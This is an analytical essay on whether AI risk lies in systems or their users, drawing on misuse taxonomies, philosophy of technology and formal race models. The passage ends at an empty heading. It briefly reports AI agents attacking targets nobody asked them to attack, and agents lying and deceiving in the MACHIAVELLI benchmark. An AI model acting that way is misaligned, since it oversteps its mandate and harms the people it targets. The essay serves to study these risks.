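# Is the danger the AI or the people who use it? Tool control and actor control in AI misuse

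## The claim, the reply and the terms

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is often about whether they come from the systems or from the people who operate them. In the tool view, AI is a neutral instrument, so the risk comes from its operators. This view matters for policy because it favours actor control (limiting, vetting, watching or punishing the people and organisations that use a system) over tool control (limiting what a system can do, or whether anyone builds or releases it).

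Carl Franzen gives a current version of this view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), an essay for the technology site VentureBeat. He worries more about people using AI to kill and harm one another than about AI exterminating humanity, which he does not expect.

The reply from competition is that rivalry pushes every controller towards the most capable systems available, so replacing a careless controller with a careful one changes little. A controller here is whoever decides how to use a system, whether a developer, a company, a government or an individual. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, made the core point in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast.

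### Three claims that travel together

The tool view usually combines three claims: AI is morally neutral, operators cause most of the risk, and rules should therefore bind operators. None of these claims entails the next. Townhall's *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, makes two of them in one sentence: "Technology is a tool; its danger or value depends on the people using it."

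Moral neutrality, which philosophers discuss as the value-neutrality thesis, concerns whether an object can be good or bad in itself. How much harm comes from operators is a separate, empirical question. A faulty gas boiler is no more to blame than any other object, but it can kill a household that followed the manual exactly. The claim that the danger comes from operators can also rest on reasoning that conflicts with neutrality, as it does in Franzen's own essay. He doesn't fear extinction because, he argues, an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This argument credits AI with values of its own, which a hammer doesn't have, and that is hard to reconcile with calling AI neutral.

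Even if operators cause most of the risk, it doesn't follow that rules should bind them. Thieves commit credit card fraud, yet US law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Townhall accepts that the danger lies in malicious users but concludes that government should regulate lightly and let companies compete to build defensive AI, because such users ignore compliance paperwork. Lawmakers can aim a rule at the model, its maker, its user or a particular use, and the choice depends on where the rule would work and what burden it would impose.

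### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Misuse is harm that a user intentionally causes with an AI system. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it in nearly the same way, excluding accidents and incompetence. They concede that the term is contentious and political, because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a government may consider its surveillance to be policing, while the people under surveillance consider it persecution.

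An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way its controller did not intend. The usual example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads the road.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this pair of headings leaves out a good deal, because both focus on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system failing. They proposed looking at structure as well. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the incentives a technology creates, without a malicious user or a malfunction. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, which worked as designed. On one prominent and still disputed account, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen the war.

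The structural perspective covers risks that would stay roughly the same if the one person nearest the harm behaved differently, because someone else would soon face the same pressures. In a plain case of misuse or accident, the same change should reduce the risk a lot. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, both would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if both were defensively minded and no AI system took part in the fighting.

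Real cases rarely fit one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues from cases like this that structure should be treated as a perspective on any risk, without a fixed list of "structural risks". One commenter on the post objects to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers probably realised they were making the car less safe.

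Another comment there borrows a finer scale from law: intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of harm), negligence (a risk the person should have known about) and accident. The middle of the scale matters here because neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes racing well. Racing, which theorists have studied with formal models, means accepting less safety to keep up with or overtake a rival. A developer who races doesn't want the harm but may know that it has become more likely.

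Other classifications divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts effects on labour markets and human autonomy as systemic. Google DeepMind uses four categories, which Axios's *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) lists as misuse, misalignment (the AI acts in ways its programmers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks. At least in Axios's summary, DeepMind's structural risks are harms caused by interactions among AI agents, with no single system at fault. That is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk, which mostly concerned pressure on people.

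Reducing one of these risks can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI pursue its users' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they also make AI pursue a malicious user's goals more faithfully. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle.

### Which people?

"The people who use it" can mean several parties. A developer trains the system, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user gives it instructions. A state can fill any of these roles and also writes the rules for everyone else. One organisation often fills several roles, as Uber did when it built its cars and put them on the road.

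The ambiguity can reverse the policy conclusion. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on human choices. He means the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, although the phrase sounds like the tool view. He says that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. Amodei runs an AI company and is defending its strategy, so his essay is weak evidence that careful building succeeds. Even so, someone can attribute all the risk to human decisions and still recommend tool control, because some of those decisions are about what the tool can do.

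States are an awkward case for actor control. Franzen, who fears people more than machines, writes that the Trump administration has given the clearest evidence yet of that danger. Anderljung and Hazell cite the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and other AI to persecute the Uyghur population. A court can punish a fraudster, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority with comparable legitimacy stands above countries. The US government restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 in response to what it saw as misuse by a state. Anderljung and Hazell write that it chose this measure partly because it could not intervene any later.

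### The misuse chain

"Later" refers to a sequence that Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse chain. An actor acquires capabilities, acts, and causes harm, and then others can respond. It is possible to intervene at each step.

At the capability step, a developer can exercise tool control by changing the model itself. OpenAI, for example, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, can also exercise actor control by checking who its customers are and cutting off those who break the terms. This kind of actor control is mostly unavailable for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run unsupervised. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could also disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Some of the capabilities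 needed for misuse have nothing to do with AI. A design for a toxin, for example, is harmless until someone obtains the chemicals to make it.

After an actor misuses AI, others can still limit the damage. Social media platforms can label or remove generated images, and security teams can use AI to find and patch the software flaws that attackers look for. Once the harm is done, authorities can prosecute the actor and change the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used the language model GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student owned up. The US government's portal for public comments later added tests to screen out bots. Such repairs are neither tool control nor actor control, so a choice between the two leaves them out.

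Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late, because more is known by then. A question about how best to break into a particular network might come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and a model's developer often can't tell which. They favour limiting capabilities when later measures are inadequate, the harm is very large, or the limit would barely affect legitimate use. Novel toxins are their clearest case, since defence is hard and a response after the attack comes too late for the victims.

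They also give a formula for what they call the misuse-use tradeoff. It multiplies four ratios:

- misuses to legitimate uses;
- the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a use;
- the rate at which the intervention correctly flags misuses to the rate at which it wrongly flags uses;
- its average effect on the misuses to its average effect on the uses.

This multiplies out to harm prevented divided by benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the intervention before counting the cost of running it. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text with a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. If a misuse filter had those rates and blocked everything it flagged, on a system with one misuse per thousand uses, it would break even only if the average misuse did about 350 times as much harm as the average legitimate use did good. Misuse to make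 a nerve agent would easily exceed that ratio, but misuse to write a phishing email might not.

### An illustration with round numbers

The following calculation is this text's own illustration, with invented figures. Take

expected harm = number of actors × share with harmful intent × chance of success × damage.

Suppose a million people have access to a model and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, intend serious harm. Each tries once a year and succeeds 1% of the time, and each successful attack does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is one successful attack a year, or $10 million.

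Halving any of the four factors reduces the answer to $5 million, whether half the users lose access, half the attackers give up, the model becomes half as useful to them, or better defences halve the damage. Because the factors are multiplied, the harm can't be divided into a share for each one, just as a door's area can't be divided into a share due to its height and a share due to its width. Townhall quotes Bill Gates in support of the tool view, but he described the weapon as a "combination" of ill intent and the latest AI tools, which is closer to the arithmetic.

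Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimate risk with a similar multiplication. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Estimated total risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of them, and no single factor played the key role in the increase. The inputs are rough estimates, supplied by nine human experts for one scenario and by language models playing the part of experts for the rest. The paper calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, it suggests that the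 simple picture needs correcting, because the factors depend partly on the tool. An AI model that doubles both the chance of success and the damage quadruples expected harm, and a limit on that model could reduce both.

Substitution, where a user denied one tool turns to another, makes tool control less effective. A limit can remove only uplift, meaning how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. Suppose the 100 attackers would each succeed 0.2% of the time without any AI. If the developer withdraws the model and nobody finds a replacement, expected harm drops from $10 million to $2 million. If 75 of them instead switch to an open-weight model that gives each a 0.8% chance, expected harm drops only to $6.5 million, a reduction of 35% rather than 80%.

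Actor control can also let attackers through and flag innocent people. A banned user can open another account, and attackers are hard to identify. If 100 people in a million were attackers, a screening test that judged 99% of people correctly would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 people who meant no harm.

Since "the tool matters less than the people" can't mean that the tool is a smaller term in the product, it has to mean that a given cut on the tool's side is less feasible than on the people's side, say because substitutes are easy to find, or that it takes more away from legitimate users. Either could be true of one system and false of another, and both can be checked against evidence.

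The formula leaves out harm without intent. If the share of malicious users is zero, expected harm is zero, yet the Uber car would still have hit someone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites a recent incident as one of his reasons for slowing down. It involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Accidents of this kind need a separate term, which is roughly the number of systems running, times the chance that one does serious damage unprompted, times the damage. Screening users for bad intent doesn't reduce that term. Structural risk is harder to express in a formula, since competitive pressure can raise several of the numbers at once without adding any malicious users. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method extends to diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, and they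 give labour market disruption as an example.

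## Philosophical arguments about whether tools are neutral

The best-known statement of the tool view is the American gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." The philosopher Joseph Pitt, who saw a version of it on a National Rifle Association bumper sticker in the late 1970s, later used it as the title of a chapter defending the value-neutrality thesis in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). He thinks the slogan is partly wrong, because people rarely kill with their bare hands and it is people with guns who do the killing, but he agrees that a gun does nothing by itself.

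Philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis that technology is neutral, according to Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), but it remains common among the public and people who build technology. In *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), Sybren Heyndels gives the examples of Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

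### Pitt's argument

Pitt argues that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. In his example, someone who is engaged to one woman promises a dying grandmother to marry another, whom the grandmother prefers. The liar still values honesty but for the moment ranks the grandmother's happiness above it. People rank values in this way when they make decisions, but artefacts such as bridges do not make decisions.

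Miller reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Artefacts embody values in a non-trivial sense only if someone can identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. Nobody can.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only trivially.

Pitt argues, for several reasons, that nobody can find values in objects. Miller quotes a passage in which Pitt imagines the drawing of a road bridge and asks someone to point to the value in it. He sees only numbers for heights and depths in the drawing, and only bricks, stones and pavement in the finished bridge. Pitt also asks whose value an object would hold. His university's football stadium might represent the president's wish for prestige, the pride of the university's members or the players' hopes of a professional career, and he sees no way to choose among them.

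The word "trivially" allows for a fallback position, that tools are value-laden only in the sense that every decision involves values. An engineer who adopts a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and that depends on how much safety matters compared with cost. If this makes the ceiling value-laden, then so is everything else anyone has made, and the label doesn't distinguish technology from anything else.

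Pitt knew that he could win the argument by defining values as something only people have, and he calls that cheating. Miller suspects that Pitt's definition does this anyway. If a value is an endorsement that motivates action, as Pitt defines it, then concrete can't contain one, and no evidence about the concrete could show otherwise.

### Bridges, benches and dynamite

The classic counterexample to the idea that tools are neutral is a set of low bridges on Long Island. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the bridges over its parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Winner considered the bridges themselves political because they continue to exclude people without anyone making a further decision. He also distinguished a type of technology from single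 examples of it, so his argument about these bridges doesn't imply that bridges in general are racist.

Historians have disputed the story. Heyndels thinks this matters less than it seems to, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and one possible bridge would refute that claim. The logic is sound, but an imaginary bridge doesn't show how common such objects are.

Miller uses a wider definition, in which a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He proposes that an artefact may be said to embody a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of his examples is the public bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. People could disagree about whether the bench meets the last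 condition, since a council could say that the bars help older people to stand up.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after Moses, but the bridges kept blocking buses (Miller accepts Winner's history for the sake of argument). Designers could have made the New York subway accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now is practically impossible. Software lasts in the same way. In 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks, and organisations often keep old programs because nobody remembers why every line is there. Pitt's point that all decisions involve values doesn't answer this, because people can reverse a decision much more easily than they can rebuild a subway.

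Michael Klenk's 2021 account relies less on what designers intended. It uses the psychological concept of affordances, the actions an object makes possible or more likely in given circumstances. A gun makes it easy to kill from a distance, and a bench with dividers is hard to sleep on. Klenk holds that artefacts embody values because people have reason to value what the artefacts afford. Affordances depend on the surroundings as well as the object, so they can change while the object stays the same. Moses's bridges, for example, would stop excluding anyone if bus companies bought lower buses.

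It is easier to check what an object makes likely than how it feels to use. Peter-Paul Verbeek, another critic of neutrality, holds that a gun turns whoever carries it into a potential gunman. Miller, who is sympathetic, reports that he carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and that it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero. A later section covers the statistics on whether guns make deaths more likely. Pitt could accept any answer to that question and still refuse to call an affordance a value, but the dispute would then be mostly about the word "value".

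Heyndels defines the neutrality thesis most carefully. Strictly read, the thesis is that artefacts *necessarily* embody no moral values, so a critic can accept that hammers are neutral and refute it with a single artefact that isn't. He also corrects Pitt's definition of a value, arguing that a value is what someone endorses, such as fairness or loyalty, rather than the endorsement itself.

Heyndels mainly argues against the claim that nobody can identify values in objects. Pitt describes a road as a physicist would, but nobody can describe a hammer as faulty using only the vocabulary of physics. They also have to know what hammers are for. Biologists work out what hearts are for, and historians do the same for buildings, using documents and records of use. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a bad value when its intended function is evil and people mostly use it for that purpose,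 as with the gas chambers of the Holocaust.

People can also use an artefact for something other than its intended purpose, and the value may then change. People came to use dynamite to kill, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel didn't intend that. An artefact can also go against a value without anyone meaning it to. In 2009, an HP camera caused controversy because it tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

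I find the last step of this argument the least secure.

Records might show that Moses wanted to keep buses out, but the people reading them make the judgement that this was wrong. Pitt could reply that the historian has found Moses's values, not the bridge's. This disagreement matters little, because Heyndels himself traces the values in artefacts to human action or culpable ignorance and holds that people are the proper targets of blame.

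The neutrality thesis is partly right, since there can be neutral tools. Heyndels also mentions a weaker thesis, on which every artefact embodies conflicting values that cancel out, though he doubts that it makes sense to add values up this way. But something isn't neutral just because it is a tool, so neutrality needs to be checked for each tool.

### Is a trained refusal a value?

Pitt excluded bridges because they make no decisions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use this reason to argue against him. Artificial agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their surroundings without direct human supervision, do choose between options. If values are what people use to rank options, then a system that reliably ranks its options by honesty or fairness embodies those values.

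Swoboda and Lauwaert require an internal model that scores the options morally and so affects the choice. Good behaviour alone isn't enough. A cash machine gives customers their correct balance, but it only follows instructions, and nothing in it represents honesty.

Pan and colleagues (2023) recorded how often AI agents lied, killed, stole and so on in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games. One agent had learned by trial and error to collect achievements. In a modified version, a separate language model rated the immorality of each available action, and a bad rating lowered the reward the agent expected from it. The modified agent behaved better in ten of thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also prompted the language model GPT-4 to be altruistic, honest and humble. It then did slightly worse on deception and better on everything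 else, and did best overall when the prompt also told it not to care about achievements.

These are games and the models are old, but a single example is enough to counter the claim that technology cannot embody values. It is less clear whether the value is in the model or in its instructions. GPT-4's morality in this test came from a paragraph of text that the next user could delete, and it seems odd to credit a tool with a value that somebody has just typed in. Training is a better example of a tool embodying a value, because it changes the model itself.

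Commercial chatbots, for example, are trained to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe and to comply with a request for a cake recipe. On Klenk's account, this tendency is a value in the tool because it makes some outcomes less likely. It plausibly passes Miller's test too, because the refusals seem to have no purpose except to prevent harm and protect the company from blame. Heyndels would look for the intended function and could find it in the developer's own documents. The tendency also meets Pitt's demand for something observable, because anyone can send a model the same thousand requests before and after the training and count the refusals.

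Pitt's definition of a value remains an obstacle because it requires endorsement. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that AI systems have beliefs, desires or consciousness. A trained refusal is therefore a value in that it ranks outcomes and steers behaviour, but this doesn't show that the system holds values as a person does.

A chatbot that helps with everything is no more neutral than one that often refuses, because both reflect a choice. A hammer has no setting for who can use it, but a chatbot has to respond to each request somehow, and its developer either decides when it refuses or leaves that to the training data. Pitt's question about whose values the chatbot reflects is still a good one. They could be those of the developer, its lawyers, the people who rated sample answers or the people who wrote the training text, and a user who disagrees may not know whom to argue with.

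A model's general abilities can be close to neutral even when its refusals embody values. Skill at writing code, for example, has many justifications besides breaking into computers, so by Miller's test it embodies no criminal values.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a separate argument in *AI safety is not a model property* that doesn't depend on whether tools are neutral. Its premise is that a model with excellent values could still help a criminal who hides his purpose.

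Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Honest people often send emails like this. The malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the fraudster doesn't have to show the model. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

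Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general. Propagandists don't need falsehoods. Research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. A propagandist can use a model to summarise the news accurately, then add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

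Other work takes a similar view. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of a whole system, and therefore as dependent on context. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

Some simple algebra shows when the argument is strong. Suppose many people send a model exactly the same request, and a share *p* of them intend harm. The model can't tell them apart by the text, so the developer can only have it answer all of them or refuse all of them. Refusing is worthwhile if

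*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*,

where *H* is the harm that each refusal of a malicious user prevents and *B* is the benefit that each honest user loses. If one email request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, *H* has to be more than 999 times *B*. If half the people making some other request intend harm, *H* only has to be larger than *B*. This is Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff for a filter with no ability to discriminate.

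The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow fit this pattern. They want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They made a similar exception for intimate images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. They still consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this would hurt honest users much less than a ban on emails would.

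Cullen O'Keefe (2024) makes a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the wider system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides use "property" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the model alone usually doesn't determine whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe means that changing the model is sometimes a sensible way to improve safety. Both can be right, just as manufacturers fit good brakes even though a car's stopping distance also depends on the road and the weather.

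If the difficulty is missing context, a provider can try to obtain it. What users say about themselves in a chat is poor evidence, since anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes asking for evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewing an account with hundreds of queries is far easier than judging one query at a time. Both methods are forms of actor control, and neither applies to someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

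The argument from context also weakens as people hand over more of a task to an AI system. A system that carries out a whole fraud, from building the fake login page to sending the emails, is given the malicious part of the task too. An attacker can split the work between several accounts or models to hide its purpose, but this takes extra effort and skill.

### When the system chooses the steps

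Someone using an ordinary tool chooses both the goal and the steps. A carpenter, for example, decides to build a shelf and controls every blow of the hammer. With an AI agent, the user sets the goal and the system chooses the steps. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that instructions to such systems typically leave the method open, which is partly why the systems are useful. The Go-playing system AlphaGo made a move that no human would have played in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. The same freedom allows a system to reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted.

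Philosophers were calling artefacts agents before AI agents were common. Kroes and Verbeek describe proposals to treat technical objects as agents because these objects actively influence what people do. Traditional ethics considers it a category mistake to call a speed bump good or a gun bad, since only agents and their acts can be judged morally. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to call a gun neutral. The word "agent" fits an AI system that observes the results of its last action and selects the next one better than it fits a speed bump, which does the same thing to every car.

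Such systems make the part of the slogan that Pitt thought was right harder to defend. A gun does nothing by itself, but an agent left running overnight with a goal and a password may do a great deal. A later section covers the Hugging Face incident and other examples.

A defender of the tool view can answer that a person still started the agent, set its goal and gave it the password. That may be enough to blame the person, much as an employer can be liable for what employees do at work. But it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. If a carpenter means well, it is safe to assume that he won't attack anyone with his hammer. An agent's behavior also depends on how the system tends to pursue its goals, even if the system isn't conscious.

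The word "tool" can fit a model in one product and not in another. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read and send is close to a typewriter. The same model is no longer comparable to a typewriter if it has access to that person's email account and instructions to settle a dispute with their landlord.

### What follows if tools are neutral

Even if Pitt is right that no object embodies values, AI systems included, very little follows for policy. The conclusion that rules should bind only people also requires the assumption that governments should restrict only things that are bad in themselves. Hardly anyone accepts that assumption for plutonium. Governments control explosives and the ingredients of nerve agents because of what a few buyers might do with them, and they don't have to show that the chemicals themselves are bad. Similarly, the inequality above includes the share of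 malicious users, the harm and the benefit, but not the moral character of the object.

Miller thinks that whether tools are neutral makes a practical difference. He argues that if death camps are neutral, engineers have to weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones, whereas if the camps embody evil, nobody should build them, even (in his example) to deal with flesh-eating zombies. But the likely use of a death camp is already reason enough not to build one, and Miller objects only that this reason is weaker. Most AI systems are more like a chemical plant than a death camp, because they have real benefits to weigh.

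Pitt worries that people who reject the neutrality of tools will blame machines for their own choices. Miller replies that arms companies also avoid responsibility, by claiming that their products are neutral. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as a technical man unconcerned with politics. Speer later wrote that he had exploited the "often blind devotion" of technicians to their tasks. With AI, a user can say that the model did it, and a developer can say that it only supplied a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the developer's excuse, although they also reject the idea of a misuse-proof model. They think developers should bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from the beneficial uses.

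Rejecting neutrality wouldn't settle the policy question either. A model with a strong trained tendency to refuse violent requests may still be very useful for fraud.

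## Formal models of competition between controllers

Formal models can show whether the reply from competition follows from a given set of assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides a way to tell which dangers the reply applies to. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks whether some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely in a world roughly like the present one, with limited policing, weak global governance and people with all sorts of motives.

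In a Type-1 vulnerability, which Bostrom also calls "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people who want mass destruction can cause it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", according to the forum summary *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*. His example of such a technology is a do-it-yourself biology kit that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

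In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another forum post, illustrates this with a Cold War in which neither superpower could be sure of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each would have had a reason to strike first so that it no longer had to fear the other's strike. In a Type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe.

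A Type-1 danger calls for actor control, because very few people would use the technology to kill millions and the harm depends on whether one of them gets it. But the control has to be almost perfect. The screening test in the first section caught 99 of 100 attackers, but the one it missed could kill millions with an easy nuke. Bostrom therefore connects his hypothesis to much stronger preventive policing and to the case for ubiquitous surveillance.

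This kind of control fails in Type 2 cases because the pressure is structural. Screening wouldn't find anything unusual about a general who wants to strike first, and any replacement would face the same enemy missiles. Bostrom thinks being able to stabilise a vulnerable world in general would also require much stronger global governance, which for now hardly exists.

AI could create both types of danger. An AI model that helps a novice make a pathogen would be a Type-1 danger, while a contest to build the most powerful AI model first is closer to Type 2a. The formal models below are about the contest.

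### A race between teams that all want to avoid disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of a race that later papers often revisit. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

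A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. It then has two options:

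- overtake, which is worth about *s* − *d*, its chance of success;
- let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team stays behind if *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at this level of safety, the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

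Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. With *e* = 1, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.1, and would do so because a rival's success is worth nothing to it and even a small chance of its own success is better. With *e* = 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5. The second team would get 0.3 by overtaking and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind, so it has no reason to cut its own safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *e* at 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

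The technology and the lead are the same in all these cases, and only the teams' attitude differs. The controllers' character therefore matters in the model, as the tool view would suggest. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Enmity does not require malice, though, because a team that wants the best for humanity can have a very high *e* if it is convinced that its rival would abuse a powerful AI. The *e* that limits the leader's safety is the second team's, because the formula comes from that team's choice. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity differed between teams, a leader determined to stay ahead would gain no safety from its own low enmity.

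In this model, a careful leader could greatly reduce the chance of disaster, but only if it gave up winning. The paper doesn't consider this case, though the same algebra covers it. If the leader in the example committed itself to complete safety whatever happened, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and would have no reason to cut it further. Even at *e* = 1, the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 80%. The commitment would be hard to make believable, because a leader that saw its rival at just under 0.8 could retake the lead while remaining almost completely safe, and then the cuts would start again.

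### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared public information with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any team's capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

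If no team knows anything, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

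| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information. Teams that can see each other's progress cut safety when the race is close, while teams with no information can't tell whether it is close. Of the other two cases, public information is safer at the lower level of enmity.

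In this table, more teams make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Raising μ always reduces the danger. With two uninformed teams and maximum enmity, μ = 2 is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little, a measure aimed at the technology rather than the people.

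### Firms that can slow down and watch each other

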